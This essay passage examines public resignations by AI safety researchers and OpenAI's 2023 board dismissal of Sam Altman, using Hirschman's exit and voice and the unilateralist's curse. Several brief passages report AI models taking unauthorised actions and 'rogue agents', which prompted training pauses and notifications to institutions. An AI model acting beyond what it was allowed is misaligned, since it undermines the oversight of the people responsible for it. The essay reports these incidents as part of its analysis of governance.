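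When the rules are unclear, even employees who don't intend to break them say less. If they knew exactly what was forbidden, they could share everything else. But after seeing three colleagues lose their jobs for reasons nobody will specify, they have to guess, and it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible. Wang wrote that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". OpenAI denies that this is the message, but it could reduce the fear more by publishing the rule than by repeating the denial.

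The problem is likely to become more common, because the companies that signed the White House accord promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. They will need contacts inside each company, and unless the contracts state what those contacts may share, each contact will have to work it out alone.

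## What does resigning in public achieve?

An employee who objects to what an AI company is doing can leave or can stay and argue. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit is any withdrawal, including a customer switching brands, and voice is trying to repair the organisation by complaining or proposing a change. When a researcher leaves without explanation, the company can't tell whether the reason was safety, pay or the commute. A public resignation combines exit and voice, because the person leaves and says why.

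Hirschman thought people object less when leaving is easy, and AI researchers can usually find another job quickly. But he also thought loyalty makes people slower to leave, and many safety staff joined their companies because they believed in the mission.

### Jan Leike, May 2024

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024, a couple of days after Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader and OpenAI's chief scientist. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time before reaching "a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). By his own account, he had raised his objections inside the company before resigning.

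Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. But OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team that month and spread its work among other groups. Platformer describes a similar pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter, where idealistic employees spoke out and the company then eliminated their team in a reorganisation. OpenAI might have broken up the team even if Leike had left quietly, since it had lost both its leaders.

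Eleven days after Leike's posts, OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. This is the change Leike is most likely to have brought about, but the link can't be shown. The scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements broke in the same fortnight and gave the board another reason to look more careful.

### February 2026

In one week of February 2026, at least four prominent people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI resigned publicly, which Tech Brew called "loud quitting". Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left with plans to study poetry. He posted a two-page letter warning that the world "is in peril", and not only from AI. The American Bazaar also reports that he said people at Anthropic often struggled to "truly let our values govern our actions".

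Two days after Sharma's letter, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay about the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's and argued that users had trusted the chatbot with an "archive of human candor".

Hitzig's complaint was much easier to act on than Sharma's. She objected to OpenAI's decision to run advertisements, so anyone could see whether the company reversed it, and it did not. Sharma named no decision that Anthropic should have made differently, so outsiders could not have told whether any later change was what he wanted.

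Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on hardware at OpenAI, resigned the following month over the company's deal with the Pentagon. Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI* quotes her as expressing "deep respect for Sam and the team". Altman had already admitted that the deal looked bad, so her resignation did not cause that admission.

### Jacob Coxon, September 2026

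Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to PBS. He resigned four months later, on 8 September 2026, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and roughly 1 million for Sharma's, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Lichtenberg thinks timing explains the post's reach better than its argument does, because people more senior than Coxon had said much the same since 2023. By September 2026 most Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, so the public was readier to hear bad news about AI. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, also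 credits timing, and points to the Hugging Face break-in and AI's recent mathematical breakthroughs.

Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for a treaty on superintelligence. Of all these resignations, this one had the clearest effect, because the politicians were reacting to the uproar over Coxon's posts. It drew attention to the risk but didn't change the law.

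It is much harder to show an effect on the companies. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building. Within a month Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and Altman had backed him, but the idea was not new. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had asked in July for tools to slow development, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had also paused some training after their models took unauthorised actions. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, according to *Labs are begging for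 someone to slow the AI race* (Axios).

### David Robinson, October 2026

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI with an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, after three and a half years at the company. He had led transparency work on the safety team and the safety reports for 12 launches. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he thinks no longer works as AI becomes more capable. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that the company was sprinting between launches and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

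Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants and busy airports, which use layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He did not think new rules and laws would be enough. A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving the live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

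OpenAI had begun to change course before Robinson's essay appeared, so these measures were not necessarily a response to it. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), the company had already cancelled the launch of its latest model over safety problems, stopped training its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. Robinson may have influenced some of those decisions while he still worked there, but there is no public evidence that he did. It would also be difficult to tell whether OpenAI did what he asked for, because an improvement in a company's culture is harder for outsiders to see than a cancelled launch.

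### Does the curse apply?

The unilateralist's curse hardly applies to resigning, because one person's departure rarely decides the outcome for everyone else. If Coxon was wrong about the danger, Anthropic lost a researcher who had worked there for four months.

The unilateralist's curse applies more strongly to accusations made on the way out, because one person can make them and nobody can take them back. The person speaking is also likely to be among the most worried. In the basic model, the most worried of ten employees will on average overestimate the danger by about 1.5 times the typical error, and the most worried of a thousand by about 3.2 times. The people who resign are not always the most worried, since savings and temperament matter too, but the public still hears mostly from the more pessimistic employees.

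Some parting accusations have been wrong. Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement (*Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*).

Coxon's case also shows how a qualification gets lost. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he feared what pressure to race would do in the future. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. This is a much milder charge than "neither company is acting responsibly", but far fewer people will have read it, and even Coxon couldn't undo the impression the first version made.

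Colleagues who stay can provide a partial check on a resigner's claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Two other safety researchers there, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported him. But Hubinger also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. He confirmed what Coxon said about the danger and how seriously staff take it, but did not endorse the accusation of irresponsibility. These three may not represent staff opinion, because employees who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to say so in public.

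The number of views a claim gets is not evidence that it is true. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim, true or false, comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it.

### Who remains

The main practical objection to resigning is that it can remove the people best able to press for change from inside. Hirschman gave the example of a declining state school. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, but they are also the ones who would have complained most effectively, so the school faces less pressure to improve. He also noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile because opponents abroad caused less trouble.

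An AI company could lose its critics in the same way. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 researchers are seriously worried about safety and 40 of them resign. If one in ten of their replacements is worried, the company has 64 worried researchers left. If the resignations deter all worried applicants, it has 60. Managers then hear fewer objections, though the danger is the same.

There is some evidence of this at OpenAI, where nearly half of the staff working on the long-term safety of advanced AI had left by August 2024, by Kokotajlo's estimate. Fortune (2024) listed eight departures besides those of Leike and Sutskever, but not all of them were protests. One of the eight, the co-founder John Schulman, said he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research. Still, one exit can encourage another. Rosie Campbell, an OpenAI safety researcher, later resigned partly because the culture had changed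 since key colleagues left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*.

Critics who resign may stay in the industry. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, where they could continue the same kind of work. This may improve Anthropic's models, but if the greatest danger comes from the least careful company, moving worried people to a more careful one could make things worse.

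How much influence an employee gives up by resigning depends on whether the company's leaders were listening. OpenAI's executives did not act on the emails from two employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in, so those two would have given up little influence by leaving. An exit can also give the people who stay more of a voice. Hirschman later studied East Germany in 1989, where growing emigration drove people who wanted to stay into the streets to demand change. On a much smaller scale, Coxon's exit prompted Hubinger, Marks and Benton to say publicly what they thought while keeping their jobs.

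### Reasons to leave anyway

Someone who stays also lends the company their reputation. Robinson's reports accompanied 12 launches, and readers may have trusted them partly because a careful person had overseen them. If he had come to believe the company was not careful enough, staying would have helped to reassure the public that it was. The drawback of resigning is that his successor may write worse reports.

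Insiders may also be unable to speak while employed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 so he could talk freely about the risks. Leaving only partly solves this problem. Kokotajlo had to risk his shares to keep even the right to criticise, and a duty of confidentiality usually outlasts the job, so former employees can often give their opinion but not the evidence for it. This helps explain why resignation letters tend to be vague, and it makes their claims harder to check.

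A resignation is also more believable than a complaint because the person gives something up. Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares were due to vest, while the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but his posts attacked that company too.

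Suppose an observer thinks a person who resigns is equally likely to be sincere or seeking attention. If a sincere person is ten times as likely as an attention-seeker to give up money by resigning, learning that the person did so raises the observer's estimate of the chance that they are sincere from 50 to 91 per cent. Resigning is weaker evidence of sincerity when someone leaves after collecting their shares, or for an equally well-paid job at a rival.

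A person can be sincere enough to give up a fortune and still be mistaken. Their judgement may be a better reason to believe the warning. Matias (2026), who knows Robinson, called him one of the most principled and pragmatic people he knew, and argued that people should take notice when someone like that decides a problem is too deep to fix from inside. This is a friend's opinion, but strangers can partly check a person's judgement by looking at whether they have a record of measured criticism and tried to fix the problem before leaving.

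A researcher can resign from a job only once, so threatening to leave may achieve more than leaving. A researcher who privately tells managers what would lead to a resignation, and gives them time to respond, keeps their influence for longer. The managers can also correct any mistake in the researcher's claims before millions of people read them.

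## What happened when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman?

On 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four were leaving the board. Many details became public only through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, in which several of the people involved testified under oath. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

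### The board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organisation. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by late 2023 but had no seat on the board. The independent directors held no shares.

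The directors therefore owed their duty to the mission, not to investors. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners and that choosing and assessing the chief executive is one of its board's most important jobs. He said a board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers had hired him, but OpenAI had described the board's responsibility in similar terms when it announced the firing.

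Six people sat on the board, so a dismissal needed four votes.

| Director | Position | Part in the firing | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Lost his job and his seat | Returned as chief executive, and rejoined the board in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President and chair of the board | Lost his seat, then resigned | Returned as president |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Voted to dismiss | Left the board, and left OpenAI in May 2024 |
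| Adam D'Angelo | Head of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Voted to dismiss | Stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted to dismiss | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | Voted to dismiss | Left the board |

Three other directors had left earlier in 2023. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, and that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

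### 17 to 22 November 2023

The four directors signed the document dismissing Altman on Thursday 16 November. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, according to Hayden Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (2026). The next day Sutskever asked Altman, who was in Las Vegas for a motor race, to join a video call. Sutskever then read out a short statement. Fortune (2024) reported that Brockman had not known what the other directors were planning. Microsoft learned of the decision moments before the directors carried it out.

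OpenAI (2023) then announced that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. On legal advice, the directors gave no examples. Brockman was supposed to lose his position as chair but remain president. He resigned within hours, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) noted reports that three more people left that day, including Jakub Pachocki, then director of research and now chief scientist.

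Altman flew home to San Francisco and began working with investors, lawyers and a communications adviser to get his job back. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Employees also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The deal would have let many of them sell stock worth millions of dollars in total. Thrive suspended the purchase within hours and indicated it would go ahead only if Altman came back.

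OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would go against its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but that this was not such a case.

Over the same weekend, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had approached the other first. He opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more open to it. The talks were very brief and, as he recalled, ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

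By Sunday 19 November, Murati was trying to bring Altman back. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and issued a statement standing by their decision to fire Altman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft, and offered jobs to the OpenAI staff who wanted to follow them.

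On Monday most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter to the board threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They wrote that the way the board had acted "jeopardized all of this work", and complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, with Murati's name first, though counts vary with the time and the source. Field gives more than 750 names, and Good Morning America describes nearly all of 800 employees signing.

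The signatures don't show how many employees wanted Altman himself back. Some who hesitated received pleading calls and messages from colleagues, and many stood to lose the share sale. Others may have wanted to keep the company together. Aschenbrenner was one of the few who refused to sign.

Sutskever signed too. He wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and had never intended to harm OpenAI. In 2026 he testified that he had signed to try to save the company from destruction (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). His regret did not mean he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty.

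The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November, San Francisco time. Altman had insisted that the directors who fired him resign, and the departing directors asked in return for an investigation of the allegations. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Altman did not initially regain his board seat. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* reports.

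### The complaints against Altman

According to Toner, no single event led to the firing. She testified that the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to the board's oversight. Their discussions about removing him began in autumn 2023, when Sutskever confided his own worries to her.

At the independent directors' request, Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He also wrote a second memo criticising Brockman. He sent both as disappearing messages to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, but not to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He believed Altman should be fired. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the New Yorker's description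 of these memos and others by Anthropic's Dario Amodei as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Many of the incidents would have seemed minor separately.

Some of the complaints concerned safety checks. In December 2022 Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. McCauley then learned from an employee that Microsoft had released an early version of a model in India without a required safety review. Altman had not mentioned this in hours of briefings.

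Another complaint concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviews models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré recounts in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, whose account differed from Altman's. OpenAI has called the matter "not a big deal".

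It is less clear that GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review. Musk's lawyers argued at trial that Altman had released it without one, but Murati testified that she had made sure it went through the panel. Sutskever said he did not know whether it had. If Murati is right, the review took place and the complaint is only about what Altman told her.

Toner gave further examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. OpenAI has said that the ownership arrangement was temporary.

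Altman had also clashed with Toner over a paper. In October 2023 she and two colleagues published a study of how governments and companies signal their intentions on AI. In it, they compared Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot favourably with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. Altman thought the criticism damaged the company. Toner says he then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Sutskever partly sided with Altman. He called the article "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and said he had at one point supported removing her.

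### Whom the directors consulted

The directors relied heavily on two senior executives, Sutskever and Murati. Sutskever was also a director, and most of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. She had given Altman a written list of complaints about his management as early as September 2022. Toner testified that what the two executives told the board materially added to its own concerns.

Sutskever had checked little of what Murati told him. His memo repeated her claims about Altman's earlier career and about Kwon, but he had not spoken to Kwon or to most of the other people it named. He said this hadn't occurred to him because he fully believed her. In the memo he suggested that the directors talk to two research leaders, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether they had. In the deposition he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge",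 though he did not say that any particular allegation was false.

Other staff had complained to the board independently. After GPT-4's release, Jan Leike, who later resigned publicly, emailed directors to say that the company was putting products and revenue ahead of safety. McCauley described warnings from senior leadership and reports that others were copying Altman's dishonesty.

Nathan Labenz, a technology entrepreneur, was one of the outside testers OpenAI invited to test GPT-4 for dangers in 2022. By his account, about a year before the firing he told a director that the testing was inadequate, and the director had not yet tried the model. OpenAI then removed him from the testing programme for discussing it with others. Labenz told this story publicly only after the firing, and there is no good evidence that his warning contributed to it.

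The directors did not consult investors or the wider staff, and did not give Altman a chance to answer the allegations before dismissing him. Sutskever said he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. He described the process as rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

The directors who fired Altman do not seem to have secured Murati's support for what came next, even though they had chosen her as interim chief executive. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati was "remarkably passive" after the firing and had no interest in telling her team that she had contributed to it. Murati wanted the board to justify its decision, while Toner thought the decision most needed Murati's own backing.

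### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between him and the directors. They found that the directors had expected it to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They also found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders or making a full inquiry. They judged that the board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons.

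Taylor told reporters that the old directors had "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop (2024). The new board said it had full confidence in Altman and Brockman. It gave Altman his seat back, elected three more directors and promised a whistleblower hotline for staff and contractors.

OpenAI did not publish a full report because, according to people involved, nobody wrote one. The lawyers briefed Taylor and Summers orally. Some people close to the inquiry alleged that it focused on finding clear crimes, paid too little attention to Altman's honesty, and did too little to protect witnesses' anonymity. Taylor called the inquiry thorough and independent. During the negotiations over his return, Altman had texted Nadella proposing the same three-person board, with Taylor handling the investigation. This doesn't show that Taylor influenced the findings. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed,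 said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

### Safety or trust?

Most of the public evidence suggests that the directors dismissed Altman because they could not rely on what he told them, rather than because they thought he was taking too many risks with AI. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Shear, who asked about the reasons before he became interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Murati testified that her own concerns were "completely management related".

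Reuters reported in the week of the firing that one of several causes was a letter to the board from researchers about a powerful new algorithm called Q*. WilmerHale's finding about the pace of development is also evidence against this explanation.

But the two motives are hard to separate completely, because the directors thought Altman had misrepresented safety reviews, among other things. Fortune (2025) cites the journalist Karen Hao's reporting that Sutskever did not think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI", and that Murati was uncomfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI. McCauley testified that she doubted whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the business when the stakes for safety were about to rise. In a May 2024 article in The Economist, she and Toner wrote that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and of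 internal safety procedures.

WilmerHale's conclusion is compatible with the two directors' account if the directors wanted reliable information partly so that they could judge safety for themselves. In that case, they could object to false assurances without claiming that any particular model was dangerous. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Toner even said OpenAI's safety reviews had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. D'Angelo, the fourth director, has said much less in public about his reasons.

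### What the trial added

WilmerHale's published summary gave no examples of what Altman had said or done. At the 2026 trial, witnesses gave examples under oath. Murati said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Asked whether he had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she replied "Not always". In recorded testimony, one former director described a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, 2026).

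The evidence also changed the picture of Murati, who in November 2023 had appeared to be one of Altman's main allies. Her texts from that weekend show her keeping him informed about the directors and telling him, after they had chosen Shear, that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". Her name was first on the employees' letter, and few of the others who signed it can have known that she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman.

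Altman denied the accusations. Musk's lawyer named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman answered that he did not know what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reports. He told the jury he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

The witnesses had interests of their own. Murati now runs a competing company, and Sutskever founded another, though he still held a financial interest in OpenAI. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats because of the decision they were defending. The written records, including Murati's 2022 list of complaints and her messages to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, are harder to dismiss on these grounds because they predate the lawsuit.

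The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk had accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves, so the jurors did not have to decide whether the directors had been right to fire Altman.

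## Can a board within its legal powers still be acting alone?

The four directors who fired Sam Altman had the legal power to do it, and the law firm that later reviewed the firing agreed. But at a staff meeting after the announcement, at least two employees asked Ilya Sutskever, one of the four, whether it was a coup or a hostile takeover. Sutskever suggested that the board had to act so that OpenAI would build AGI that benefits everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*.

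Both sides could have been right, because "acting alone" can mean acting without legal power, without a group decision, or without the agreement of the people who will have to live with the result.

| Act | Legal power | Group decision | Agreement of the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers | No | No | No |
| A veto in the United Nations Security Council | Yes | No, one state is enough | No |
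| American microbiologists' pause on recombinant DNA research, 1974 | Not needed | Yes | Scientists agreed, but nobody asked the public |
| OpenAI's dismissal of Altman | Yes | Yes, four of six directors | No |

Having the legal power to act doesn't protect anyone from the unilateralist's curse. The permanent members of the Security Council hold their vetoes lawfully, yet one member's mistaken veto can block a resolution that everyone else rightly wants. A group vote does protect against it, because more than one person must be mistaken for a bad decision to pass. Getting the agreement of the people affected can also catch mistakes, but people value it mostly because they want a say in what happens to them.

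### Why the board was not a lone actor

OpenAI deliberately made its directors responsible for putting humanity first. Fortune (2023) quotes the company's charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." OpenAI had also warned investors that they might never make any money. Nobody outside the board agreed to Altman's dismissal, but investors and staff had joined an organisation whose nonprofit board could dismiss him.

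The board also followed two of the remedies that Bostrom and colleagues propose, deferring to existing institutions and holding a majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues favor majority voting because it in effect follows the median estimate, so one person with an extreme opinion can't decide the matter.

A third argument is that nobody else could have fired Altman. The curse requires several actors, and if the board counts as one actor, it was the only one. A commenter made the same point in an online discussion of a related decision, the grant through which Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, obtained a seat on OpenAI's board. The commenter said the curse matters only if other people could also have taken the action.

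The voting rule made a mistaken dismissal unlikely. Altman and Greg Brockman would presumably have voted against it, so the other four directors all had to agree. In the basic model, if the dismissal would do harm, with a true value of −1, the chance that four independent directors all wrongly favour it is less than one in a thousand. If it would do good, with a true value of +1, there is an even chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it.

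Sutskever's conduct fits this picture, since he could not remove Altman alone and waited until he had the votes. Bostrom and colleagues describe keeping an opinion while leaving the decision to the group as "comply in action, defy in thought."

The argument has some weak points. The four directors relied on much the same evidence from Sutskever and Mira Murati, so they were not independent judges. If they all made the same error, their decision was no safer than one person's. Sutskever also waited for a favourable board. Early in 2023 it had nine members, so a dismissal would have needed five votes, and someone who can choose when to act has more than one chance to win. Two of the six directors, including Altman, did not know that the other four were deciding. Their votes would not have changed the result, but if they had known, Altman could have answered the accusations.

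### Why it may have been one anyway

Four people made a decision that affected about 770 employees, investors who had put in billions of dollars, and everyone who used OpenAI's products. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar case, in which three people can take an action that would affect millions of others. Two of the three think the action would be best, but almost all of the others think it would do harm. A majority vote among the three would approve it, but Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it might be morally better to hold or imagine a vote among everyone affected.

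The answer then depends on who belongs in that vote. If only the staff vote, the board would have lost, since more than 700 of them signed the letter against it. But the charter makes humanity the beneficiary, and nobody knows how humanity would have voted. Most people in November 2023 had probably never heard of Altman's disputes with his board. The staff and investors were a small share of the people affected, and they stood to lose the most money.

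Bostrom and colleagues also give a reason for leaving some people out. They imagine five countries that can each carry out a project to cool the climate. Four agree to accept a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. They suggest it may be unfair to let the fifth country influence the others when it won't make the same sacrifice. The directors saw Altman in roughly this way, as someone who would join a discussion about his dismissal but would not accept losing. His conduct after the firing supports that view. This reasoning applies less fairly to the staff, because nobody had asked them to accept a vote before they threatened to leave.

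A further problem arises when there are several boards. Bostrom and colleagues point out that deferring to national law does not help with international problems, because the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it, which recreates the unilateralist situation among countries. The same problem arises among AI companies. Suppose five companies could each release a dangerous kind of model, with a true value of −1, and each has a five-member board that decides by majority. Each board wrongly approves release about 3 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one of the five does so is about 15 per cent, almost as high as for one person deciding alone.

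This applies much more to releasing models than to firing Altman, since no rival's board could have fired him. But it bears on Helen Toner's remark that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Microsoft had offered jobs to any OpenAI staff who wanted them, so the same people could have continued the same work at a company without a nonprofit board. One board can push ahead without the others but can't make the whole industry stop, so OpenAI's directors could have ended OpenAI without doing much to slow AI development.

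### Would consultation have warned Altman?

Toner has said that the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers because they expected Altman to fight back as soon as he suspected anything.

Their worry was reasonable. If each person they consulted had a one in ten chance of warning Altman, the chance that at least one would do so was 27 per cent with three people, 65 per cent with ten and over 99 per cent with fifty. Each of them could have warned him whatever the others thought, so the directors would have created a new unilateralist situation by trying to get out of one. Because all four votes were necessary, Altman would have needed to win over only one director, and he would have had the powers of a chief executive while he tried.

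But the same numbers suggest that the directors could have risked asking a few more people. They had discussed the matter for weeks with two senior executives and some lawyers, apparently without Altman learning of it. Jason Kwon would have been the most useful person to add, because Murati's complaint about GPT-4 Turbo depended on what Altman had said about Kwon's legal advice. They could also have asked the directors who had left that year, who knew Altman and had no OpenAI job to lose. Reid Hoffman, one of those directors, would have been a poor choice because, as Platformer notes, he had co-founded a rival company two months after leaving.

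It also matters why a warning would have defeated the decision. The decision would have failed for a bad reason if Altman had pressured a director or lied to one, but for a good reason if he had shown that an accusation was false or if senior staff had explained that most employees would leave with him. The directors' most damaging mistake was misjudging how the employees would react, and almost any senior manager could have corrected it.

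The need for secrecy also ended on Friday, when Altman joined the video call and learned of the decision. The directors could then have explained it to staff without warning anybody. They had other reasons to stay quiet, including legal advice and perhaps the wish to protect Murati and others who had confided in them. On Sunday night they sent staff a memo that repeated their complaint about Altman's lack of transparency but gave no example. Emmett Shear, whom they had just chosen as interim chief executive, reportedly threatened to leave unless they explained themselves.

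### A decision that others could reverse

The unilateralist's curse is most serious when nobody can undo the act, and Altman was back as OpenAI's CEO five days after the board fired him. One could conclude that the board's decision was never really unilateral. If staff and investors could reverse it, the directors had only made a proposal, which others then rejected at a later stage, as researchers reject a bad molecule after a drug trial.

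This check is useful only if the people doing the checking are more likely to cancel a bad decision than a good one, and there is good reason to doubt that they were. The employees could have lost the share sale, and Gizmodo quotes Toner's other explanation, that people did not appreciate "how scared people are to go against Sam". She said employees had seen him retaliate against critics, and that others had presented them with only two possibilities, Altman's return with a new board or the end of OpenAI. Toner was explaining her own defeat and may be partial, but the employees' financial stake is not in dispute.

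Suppose staff would have revolted 95 per cent of the time if the firing was a mistake and 80 per cent of the time if it was right. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should then raise the chance of a mistake from 50 to only 54 per cent after the revolt. The revolt was very weak evidence that the firing was wrong, though it was strong evidence that the firing would not work.

The reversal also depended on individual companies. Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave believable by offering them jobs, and Thrive Capital could hold up the share sale by itself. In a commentary for Fortune (2023), Ann Skeet observed that Microsoft seemed the clearest about whose interests it had to protect, which were its own. A single company with enough money could therefore block the directors' decision, even though nobody had asked it to act for humanity.

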